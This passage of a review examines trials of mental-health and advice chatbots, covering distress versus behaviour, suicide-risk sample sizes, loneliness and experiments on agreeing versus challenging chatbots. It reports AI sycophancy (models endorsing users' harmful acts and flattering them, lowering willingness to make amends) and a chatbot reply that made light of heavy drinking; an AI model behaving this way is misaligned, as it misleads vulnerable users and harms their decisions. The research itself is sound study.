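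Feng and colleagues also judged 25 of the 31 trials to be at high risk of bias and rated their certainty in the pooled results as low or very low. Most trials relied on participants' own reports, and people who knew they had used the chatbot may have reported the improvement they expected. In more than half of the trials, over a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. Only three of the chatbots were generative, so the pooled results mostly describe an older kind of software than the assistants people now turn to for comfort.

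The comparison between the two averages is unreliable because the distress figure includes 15 trials that are not in the behaviour figure. A fairer test would calculate both effects within the six trials behind the behaviour figure. If distress had fallen by only 0.15 in those six, the two effects would have been similar.

Chatbots that sent check-in reminders changed users' behaviour more than those that didn't. A reminder can prompt someone to act without making them feel better. The chatbots were also tested in different trials, so other differences among them could explain the result.

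### Trials that asked what people did

*Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Hong Kong. The researchers randomly assigned 285 adults to a waiting list or to ten short chatbot conversations, one a day, on topics such as anger, stress and loneliness. The chatbot followed a script, and users picked their answers from a menu. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked participants to rate how much they did each of 20 things to look after themselves, such as exercising and eating healthily.

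The article's summary reports a significant improvement in self-care behaviour (*d* = 0.36), but this is the change in the chatbot group's own answers over time. The differences between the groups were smaller.

| Outcome | Difference between groups after 10 days (*d*) | Difference at the last follow-up (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use online self-care | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Self-care behaviour | 0.26 | 0.08 |
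| Depression | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The difference in behaviour after ten days narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and it had almost disappeared by the last follow-up. Intentions changed about twice as much as behaviour, roughly the ratio that Webb and Sheeran found across 47 experiments. The comparison is loose because the intention question was about using online programmes, while the behaviour questions were about everyday habits.

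The result for intentions also shows how comparison with a waiting list can exaggerate a chatbot's effect. After ten days, the chatbot group's average intention score had risen by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, while the waiting group's had fallen by 0.53. So about half of the difference came from people losing interest while they waited.

Dropout may also have made the chatbot look more effective than it was. More people left the chatbot group than the waiting group, and those who left the trial had been more depressed and anxious at the start than those who stayed. The statistical model partly adjusts for missing answers, but it can't correct for people leaving because the chatbot was making them worse. Tong, Wong and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events, but they don't know why people withdrew.

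Substance use is a better test than general self-care because each cigarette or drink is an act, and researchers can check some reports against breath, blood or urine tests. Feng and colleagues found four trials of chatbots that supported people with substance use and addiction, including one for smokers and one for patients with methamphetamine use disorder. The methamphetamine trial didn't report enough data to be included in the pooled average. That average combined smoking with mindfulness and other outcomes, so it can't show how many people quit smoking.

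The trials of general therapy chatbots add little evidence on this point. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who drank ten or more units of alcohol a week or used drugs more than weekly, which left few participants who could have cut down much. In one exchange in the Woebot trial, a user said only that they felt hungover, and the generative version replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Its designers had built it to respond warmly to a user's mood, but this reply made light of heavy drinking.

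Campellone and colleagues classed the reply as undesirable, but it passed their safety check. The software scored 100% on that check, which covered medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. A reply can pass it and still encourage the habit the user came for help with.

### Suicidal behaviour

In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for research on chatbots and suicide risk. Eleven studies met their criteria, and only one was a completed randomised trial. It was a pilot of Jaspr Health, a tablet app for suicidal patients in emergency departments. Patients who used the app received more of the care that guidelines recommend, were less agitated and were more satisfied than those who didn't. The reported results don't cover suicide attempts, though better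 care may well prevent them later.

Elbarbary and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots designed around clinical methods show meaningful efficacy. They base this on Jaspr Health and on a second chatbot that was rated well for ease of use, emotional support, safety and similar qualities. This evidence is a reason to test such chatbots further, but it doesn't show that anyone was less likely to attempt suicide.

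The same review cites a pooled analysis of 19 randomised trials of mental health apps that people use without a therapist. The apps reduced depression modestly (effect size 0.33) but had no significant effect on suicidal ideation or self-injury. This is about the closest the trials come to showing that distress can fall without a matching change in harmful behaviour, but self-injury may have been too rare for them to detect a useful reduction. Many mental health apps also don't converse with users.

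The therapy chatbot trials can't show whether chatbots prevent harm, partly because they excluded most of the people whose behaviour could have shown it. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. These were sensible precautions with untested software.

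They also limit what "no serious adverse events" can mean. If none of the 322 people who had Limbic Care attempted suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 322, or about 0.9%, by a standard rule of thumb. It could be higher still for people at higher risk than those in the trial.

### What CBT achieves with people at risk

CBT provides a benchmark because researchers have tested it on people who were already suicidal and measured their later behaviour. In *The efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy on reducing suicidal symptoms among adults*, Tong, Zhang and Jiao (2025) pooled 28 randomised trials with 5,883 participants. In the ten trials that measured suicidal and self-harming behaviour within six months, with 1,658 participants, the odds of such behaviour were 28% lower with CBT (odds ratio 0.72, plausible range 0.53 to 0.97). If 20 in every 100 people in the comparison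 group harmed themselves, about 15 in every 100 would do so with CBT.

Some of the pooled CBT trials used internet programmes, so 0.72 doesn't measure the effect of human therapists alone. The comparison groups ranged from usual care to waiting lists. The plausible range nearly reaches 1, so the real benefit could be very small.

CBT's effects on suicidal thoughts and behaviour also differed over time. CBT reduced suicidal ideation in the first six months (−0.25), but between six and twelve months the difference shrank to −0.06, which chance could explain. The reduction in suicidal and self-harming behaviour held over the same period, with an odds ratio of 0.73. The two calculations use partly different sets of trials, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern resembles that in the emergency department studies, where attempts fell and ideation did not.

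Researchers who judge a chatbot only by its effect on suicidal ideation might reject one that helps people get through a crisis without acting on suicidal thoughts. They might also approve one that eases those thoughts for an evening but leaves people no better prepared for the next crisis.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose a chatbot reduced suicidal and self-harming behaviour exactly as much as CBT did, with an odds ratio of 0.72, and that one person in 200 in the control group would act in this way during the trial. The number of people each group needs is approximately

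> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group who act and p₂ is the share of the chatbot group who do. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

1. The control group's share is p₁ = 0.005, so its odds are 0.005 ÷ 0.995 = 0.00503.
2. Multiplying by 0.72 gives odds of 0.00362 in the chatbot group, which is a share of p₂ = 0.0036.
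3. The difference between the shares is 0.0014, or 14 people in every 10,000.
4. Putting the unrounded shares into the formula gives about 34,600 people per group, or 69,000 in all.

The difference between the groups affects the required sample size most because the formula squares it, so halving the difference makes the required trial about four times as large. If 17% of participants dropped out, as in the Limbic trial, researchers would have to recruit about 83,000 people to finish with 69,000. Even detecting a halving of the rate, a much stronger effect than CBT's, would require a trial of nearly 19,000.

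None of the therapy chatbot trials is anywhere near that size. In a trial of 540 people, researchers should expect two or three acts if the rate is one in 200. Even combined, the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed have less than half of the 69,000 people, and combining them would help only if they had all counted the same acts.

The numbers fall quickly when the act is more common:

| Share of the control group who act | Share with an odds ratio of 0.72 | People needed per group | Total |
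|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.36% | 34,600 | 69,000 |
| 1% | 0.72% | 17,300 | 35,000 |
| 10% | 7.4% | 1,850 | 3,700 |
| 20% | 15.3% | 1,010 | 2,000 |

A trial of 2,000 people is expensive but possible. To reach a rate of 20%, researchers would have to recruit people who had recently harmed themselves, a group the Woebot and Limbic researchers excluded. They would also need staff ready to step in, as staff did 15 times in the Therabot trial. Each successful intervention would prevent an act the researchers were trying to count, so a safe trial would need more people than the formula gives.

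## Experiments on everyday support and advice in the general public

Everyday acts are common enough to measure in a trial of ordinary size. In the weeks after talking about their problems, many people will apply for a job or call a sister they have quarrelled with. Researchers can ask a few thousand people whether they did such things and compare the groups, as long as people answer honestly.

### Acting on advice without feeling better

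*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants, who broadly matched the UK's adult population, each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,046 of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the other 256 to talk about a hobby.

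Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The first share is only about a quarter higher than the second, although the odds ratio is about 2.1.

The researchers hadn't told the chatbot to advise people in the hobby group, but GPT-4o did so anyway, making about four suggestions in every ten exchanges. The hobby figure of 59.5% therefore mostly reflects how readily people say they followed a suggestion, including an easy one such as trying a new walking route. It is not the rate at which people act without advice.

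Someone whom the chatbot told to sleep more can say they followed the advice after a single early night, and someone who was already going to ring their sister can credit the chatbot. Participants may also misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. These problems probably raise the figures in both groups, so the 16-point difference between them is better evidence than the 75.6%.

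Even the difference between the groups is hard to interpret because they got different advice. Advice about a marriage may be easier to remember than advice about gardening, or it may be so vague that almost anything counts as following it. In a stricter trial, researchers would ask everyone at follow-up about the same list of acts, regardless of what they had discussed with the chatbot. One such act could be phoning someone they had quarrelled with.

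The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group (−0.09). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04). About 6 to 8% of people in each group had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, so there was no sign that talking about problems made more people ill.

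If the self-reports are roughly right, the conversations changed what people did without changing how they felt. In the two-path model, this is a direct effect on behaviour that does not depend on relief. In the pooled trials of therapy chatbots, by contrast, feelings changed more than health behaviours. One reason feelings did not change here may be that a single useful act is too small to move a score covering most of a person's life. A useful act can also make someone feel worse for a while, as asking a manager for fewer hours might.

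People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of the hobby group. Following advice about hobbies seems unlikely to do as much for someone's well-being as solving a personal problem. A simpler explanation is that people who were ready to make changes both followed advice and felt better.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Asking it to stress safety or to suggest concrete steps made no clear difference to how many people followed its advice. Giving it the participant's personal details raised the share who followed it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

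Participants didn't seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that was hard to reverse or had large consequences. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. A language model estimated the stakes from the transcripts, so those categories are rough.

A separate model, trained on experts' ratings, checked each reply and replaced any it classified as harmful before the participant could read it. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, and the trial can't show whether they would have followed that advice.

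The study offers limited evidence about the comforting part of a reply. Overall sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed advice, but flattery and attempts to win the user's approval did when the researchers analysed them separately. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results. They also didn't assign flattery at random, so people who draw compliments from a chatbot may also be more inclined to follow its advice. Experiments that vary how much a chatbot agrees with its users can test this more directly.

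### A month of daily conversations

Studying the effects of confiding in a chatbot every day requires more than a single conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and subject (personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice).

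Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people or emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who chose to use it more than the trial required had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the researchers didn't assign the extra use, and lonely people may have more reason to keep talking.

The comparison between topics comes close to a randomized test of emotional support, because about 43% of conversations in the personal group were mainly about emotional support and almost none were in the non-personal group. Loneliness didn't differ significantly between the two groups after a month, but with roughly 330 people in each, the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

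Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether daily use is better or worse than none. The researchers also analysed fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who missed too many daily tasks or sent too few messages. That would have excluded someone who found the conversations upsetting and stopped.

Before and after the month, the same participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a person or both. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed their answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

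| Assigned conversations | Would choose a chatbot, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Most people in every group still preferred a person to a chatbot, but that preference fell by about ten percentage points in the personal group. Practice with the software alone doesn't explain the shift, since the non-personal group had as much practice and hardly changed. Before they started, 31.6% of the personal group were willing to choose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance rarely produces a gap that large in groups of this size, so dropout may have made the groups less alike. Shi and colleagues still found the shift after adjusting for each person's starting preference.

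Soothing replies were associated with a larger shift towards chatbots. Participants whose chatbot more often described their feelings as understandable were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end (odds ratio 1.98 per standard deviation increase in such replies). Frequent chatbot empathy was the strongest predictor of not choosing a person (odds ratio 0.55). But people who tell a chatbot more of their troubles give it more opportunities to comfort them, and they may already have been shifting towards chatbots.

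### Getting the listener they didn't choose

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which participants recalled a strong emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a stranger, who was another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, and participants knew which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, in the other. The human listeners and the AI had the same instructions to respond with support and empathy.

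Most people asked for the AI rather than a stranger (70% in the GPT-4o experiment and 63% in the Claude experiment). They expected a stranger to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental. It matters that the alternative was a stranger, because at the start of the 28-day trial, where the question could include friends and family, about 82% would have gone to a person.

People who wanted the AI and got it were the most satisfied. On a seven-point scale, they were 1.2 points more satisfied than people who wanted the AI but got a person. Among people who wanted a person, those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who got a person, but they didn't find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable. A language model that scored the transcripts rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had wanted the AI, even though those who had wanted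 it were more satisfied with it.

AI's advantage in emotional support appeared mainly among people who already preferred AI, which weakens the common finding that AI gives better emotional support than people do. The human listeners were also amateurs who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with about 57 for the AI, so some of the AI's advantage may come from writing more.

After the conversation, participants chose again between an AI and a person for the next time something upset them. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a person. A single short conversation can therefore affect whom people say they will turn to, at least when they are asked a minute later.

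After talking with a stranger, participants rated that person as 1.2 points less judgemental than they had expected a stranger to be. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead because they fear judgement wouldn't find this out. This pattern resembles the reassurance cycle, in which relief keeps people from testing a fear, but the experiments were too short to show whether it happens.

The assignment wasn't perfectly random. If the software couldn't find a human partner within three minutes, it assigned the participant to the AI. In the GPT-4o experiment, a technical error also sent a batch of 50 people to the AI. The researchers excluded 34 of them at random and recruited replacements for the human group. The second experiment didn't have the batch error and produced a similar pattern, so the error probably didn't cause the result.

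These are stated preferences. Shi and colleagues didn't record whether anyone later called a friend or opened a chatbot. People often don't act on their intentions, so a ten-point drop in willingness to choose a person may mean a smaller drop in actual conversations.

### Comparing chatbot users with people left alone

A French experiment did include questions about time with other people, and it had the comparison group that the earlier 28-day trial lacked. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual.

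Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their conversations with the AI as pleasant.

With 12,365 participants, the trial could detect a difference as small as about *d* = 0.05, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. A statistically significant result could therefore reflect only a very slight average increase in loneliness. Participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do, and a month of daily personal conversations could make people notice their loneliness more.

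Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out. This explanation fits the theory of co-rumination, but it is a guess. The researchers also asked people to confide in AI even if they didn't want to. If Shi and colleagues are right that people value AI support more when they have chosen it, the average French participant may have got less from the conversations than a willing user would.

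*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* approaches the question from the other direction.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers randomly assigned some participants to stop using AI for two weeks. Their loneliness fell more than that of people who kept using it (β = −0.099, *p* = 0.028), and they socialised more. The researchers asked participants about their socialising repeatedly during the two weeks, which reduces forgetting compared with asking once at the end.

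The people who stopped using AI did so for everything, including ordinary tasks, so the result may have little to do with emotional support. Their working hours didn't change significantly, which makes it less likely that they socialised more because they worked less. They were somewhat more satisfied with their social contacts, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

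*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes an experiment with 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary.

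The chatbot in that experiment didn't make the students lonelier, so the French result may depend on how people use AI or what they give up to use it. A fellow student can also become a friend in a way that a chatbot can't. For new students, meeting someone may have mattered more than the quality of the messages.

Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, without assigning anyone to use a chatbot. People who increased their chatbot use reported more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but the researchers found no significant effect in the other direction. Loneliness could therefore partly explain why some people in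 the 28-day trial used chatbots heavily.

### Healthy volunteers and safer chatbots

Most of these participants were ordinary volunteers, few of whom were likely to do anything seriously harmful during a study. Luettgau and colleagues also tested only one short conversation and warn against applying their results to vulnerable people who talk to chatbots for months.

Researchers also make their chatbots safer before testing them. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main study. This was sensible, but it removed a behaviour that could matter a great deal to someone already furious with a friend.

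In the same study, some chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had details from a questionnaire about the participant, and others had neither. Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they thought it was, more than this personal information did. This is a reason to be careful with results from a single conversation, because a 20-minute trial would miss changes that build up over repeated use.

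The UK advice trial, the 28-day trial and one of the choice experiments all used GPT-4o, and newer models may comfort and advise people differently. The choice experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same preferences as the one with GPT-4o, so that finding doesn't depend on a single model. This is weaker evidence about the effects of advice, because a model that recommends different actions could lead people to act differently even if they like it just as much.

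## Experiments that compare agreeing with challenging chatbots

In most of the trials described so far, each chatbot gave all its users much the same kind of reply. Three papers from 2026 report experiments that varied how far a chatbot sided with its user and kept the rest of the conversation as similar as possible. These are the most direct tests of whether people decide differently when a chatbot endorses them than when it corrects them.

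### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots endorse what people do. They sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They then used a language model (an "LLM judge") to label whether each reply endorsed the user's action.

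| Messages | Number | Models' average endorsement rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had voted to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | 47% | none reported |

Cheng and colleagues write that models endorsed everyday actions 48% more than people did. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87% for models against 39% for people, because they label each model with its difference from the human rate. Their headline figure of 49% is probably in percentage points too. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster.

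The rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts took a side. If 47% of those endorsed the act, about one in ten of all the replies did. That is much lower than 47%, but still a lot of approval for acts like forgery.

Some endorsements also reassured the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot answers, "You did what's right for you." This contradicts what the user said, so a test that counted only agreement with the user's claims would miss it.

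### Agreement and the willingness to make up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four quarrels, but participants didn't know that. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with an agreeing or a disapproving chatbot.

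All participants then used seven-point scales to rate how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect of agreement on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
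| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as coming from AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 points (about 43%) | −1.04 points (about 21%) |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (about 25%) | −0.49 points (about 10%) |

The percentages describe average ratings, so the last row doesn't mean that 10% fewer people would apologise. It implies that average willingness was about 4.9 with the disapproving chatbot and 4.4 with the agreeing one. Both averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so even people whose chatbot agreed with them were, on average, somewhat willing to make up.

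The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. People who recall a real quarrel know far more about it than a chatbot can tell them in one reply, and many will have already made up their minds. The effects on imagined quarrels are therefore probably larger than those on real ones.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones (an odds ratio of 3). A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, because someone might really send it. But Cheng and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and they don't report that anyone sent a letter. None of their outcomes directly observes behaviour.

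### Warmth made no difference

The experiment with two styles comes closest to separating soothing from endorsement. Half of the replies sounded warm, informal and personal, and half neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't change the effect of agreement. In the party example, this suggests that "She set out to humiliate you" would do more to keep the quarrel going than "That sounds horrible."

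The result is good evidence that the chatbot's agreement, not its warmth, made people less willing to reconcile. It is much weaker evidence about whether a soothing reply could stop a furious person from doing something harmful, because a friendly style isn't quite the same as soothing, and people imagining a quarrel have little distress to soothe.

Telling participants that a person had written the reply did not change the effect of agreement. Agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. They may have given its agreement more weight, or they may have called it objective because it agreed with them.

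Agreeing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often than disapproving ones did, so the experiments varied both whether the chatbot agreed and how often it offered that point of view. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a reply that suggested the friend "was performing for the others" without telling the user they were wrong. Such a reply might have made people as willing to repair things as the disapproving replies did.

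Agreeing chatbots may reduce people's efforts to make amends partly by relieving their guilt. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which mindfulness meditation had both effects.

### The missing comparison group

Everyone in these experiments received a reply, so the results show only the difference between agreement and disapproval. If people who talked to no one about their quarrel would have rated their willingness to repair it at 4.9, then agreement lowered it by half a point and disapproval had no effect. That would be a reason to worry about agreeing chatbots. If they would have rated it at 4.4, then agreement had no effect and disapproval raised it by half a point, which would be a reason to build chatbots that challenge users.

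Cheng and colleagues also did not include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. This supports the worry that a user might take a purely soothing reply as permission.

It is also unclear how often agreement did harm in the live chats. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due, but for the real quarrels the researchers had only the participant's account. The other person may have treated some participants badly, and a chatbot that talked those participants into apologising would not have helped them.

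### The letter in *Science* and the reply

In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments had established a causal effect but questioned their method and interpretation. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), concerns the study's human answers, which came from sources such as highly rated online comments. Meng argued that these may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they probably flatter each other too.

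Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right comparison depends on what people expect AI to be. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many users see a chatbot as a neutral source. Their findings also held with the judgements of paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with a user more or less than outsiders do.

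Meng's objection applies to the claim that chatbots agree more than people do, not to the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another. But it matters for predicting what would happen if people stopped using chatbots for advice, since a user who had phoned a fiercely loyal friend instead might still have been told "Post them."

Meng also warned that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic, which could discourage people from using them. Cheng and colleagues replied by pointing to the experiment with two styles, in which a friendly tone didn't account for the effects. A chatbot can therefore stay warm while disagreeing, although participants rated the agreeing replies more highly.

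### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, mainly compared an agreeing chatbot, which supported the user's views, with a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without taking a side. Every version of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. GPT-4o tended to agree with users even without instructions to do so, so the researchers had a language model remove any remaining approval from the neutral replies before participants saw them.

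The researchers began with three short studies. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. They wanted understanding and care much more from someone close to them than from AI (*d* = 0.77). The same was true of validation and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64). They valued practical information about equally from both.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot. Those who got the agreeing version felt it gave them more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), but no more information. The agreeing chatbot therefore provided what people said they wanted mainly from friends and family.

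The third study asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to for advice, then had them talk to one of the chatbots. After the agreeing version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.27). That feeling might be healthy for someone who keeps going over the same insult, but it could keep others from talking to a person who would have helped.

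The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome | Agreeing compared with neutral chatbot (*d*) | Could chance easily explain it? |
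|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.33 | No (*p* = 0.03) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.26 | No (*p* = 0.02) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.18 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.05 | Yes |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | 0.01 | Yes |

Social satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the agreeing group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by about half a point, but in the agreeing group the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so something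 else may have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

The group without a chatbot can't be used to tell whether agreement lowered social satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it. The researchers measured social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but this group filled in surveys only at the start and the end.

The clearest result on behaviour is that people in the agreeing group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group, though they enjoyed their social life slightly less. Time with friends and family dropped in the French experiment, but that experiment compared daily AI conversations with none. The two results are compatible because such conversations could take up time whether or not the chatbot agrees.

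People in the agreeing group felt better after their conversations and intended more strongly to follow the chatbot's advice. That advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice. If they acted on it, the agreeing chatbot would have made their behaviour worse while making them feel better. Participants answered survey questions about what they had done on the chatbot's advice, but the article's main results cover only what they intended to do. Most people in the UK trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice, so participants here may have acted on their intentions too.

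The better mood after each chat didn't lead to lasting improvement. Over the three weeks, emotional well-being was no different with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral or challenging one.

### No rise in blame

Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether social satisfaction fell because people who discuss a quarrel with an agreeing chatbot come away thinking worse of the other person. They tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one did, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's side.

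This finding may be compatible with the *Science* study, in which agreement made people feel much more in the right. The two teams asked different questions, and someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. The comparison groups also differed. If the effect in the *Science* experiments arose mostly because disapproval made people doubt themselves, comparing agreement with neutral responses instead would remove most of it.

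But people may have taken the neutral chatbot's replies as approval. Both versions could then have raised blame by the same amount, and the experiment would have found no difference between them. The neutral version presented several perspectives, which makes this less likely, but ruling it out would require a comparison group of people who discussed their quarrels with nobody.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

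*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chat. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and judging a public policy. In one decision, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would double whatever they sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost.

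Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk for a few minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary products, or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Most of the decisions involved real money.

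If chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour, then people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Without a chat, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning towards a higher number by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning towards a lower one by 0.103:

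> change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, from 1.03 to about 0.81, even though the chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised supporting the user's leaning. The estimates pointed towards a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

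With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning. The gap shrank by only 0.033 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain, so people who used this version ended up about as far apart as people who hadn't chatted at all. The extra agreement cancelled the conversation's moderating effect but didn't make people's choices more extreme on average.

A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because someone's first leaning may have been right. But in tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests they learned something from it.

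### How slanted advice can still moderate

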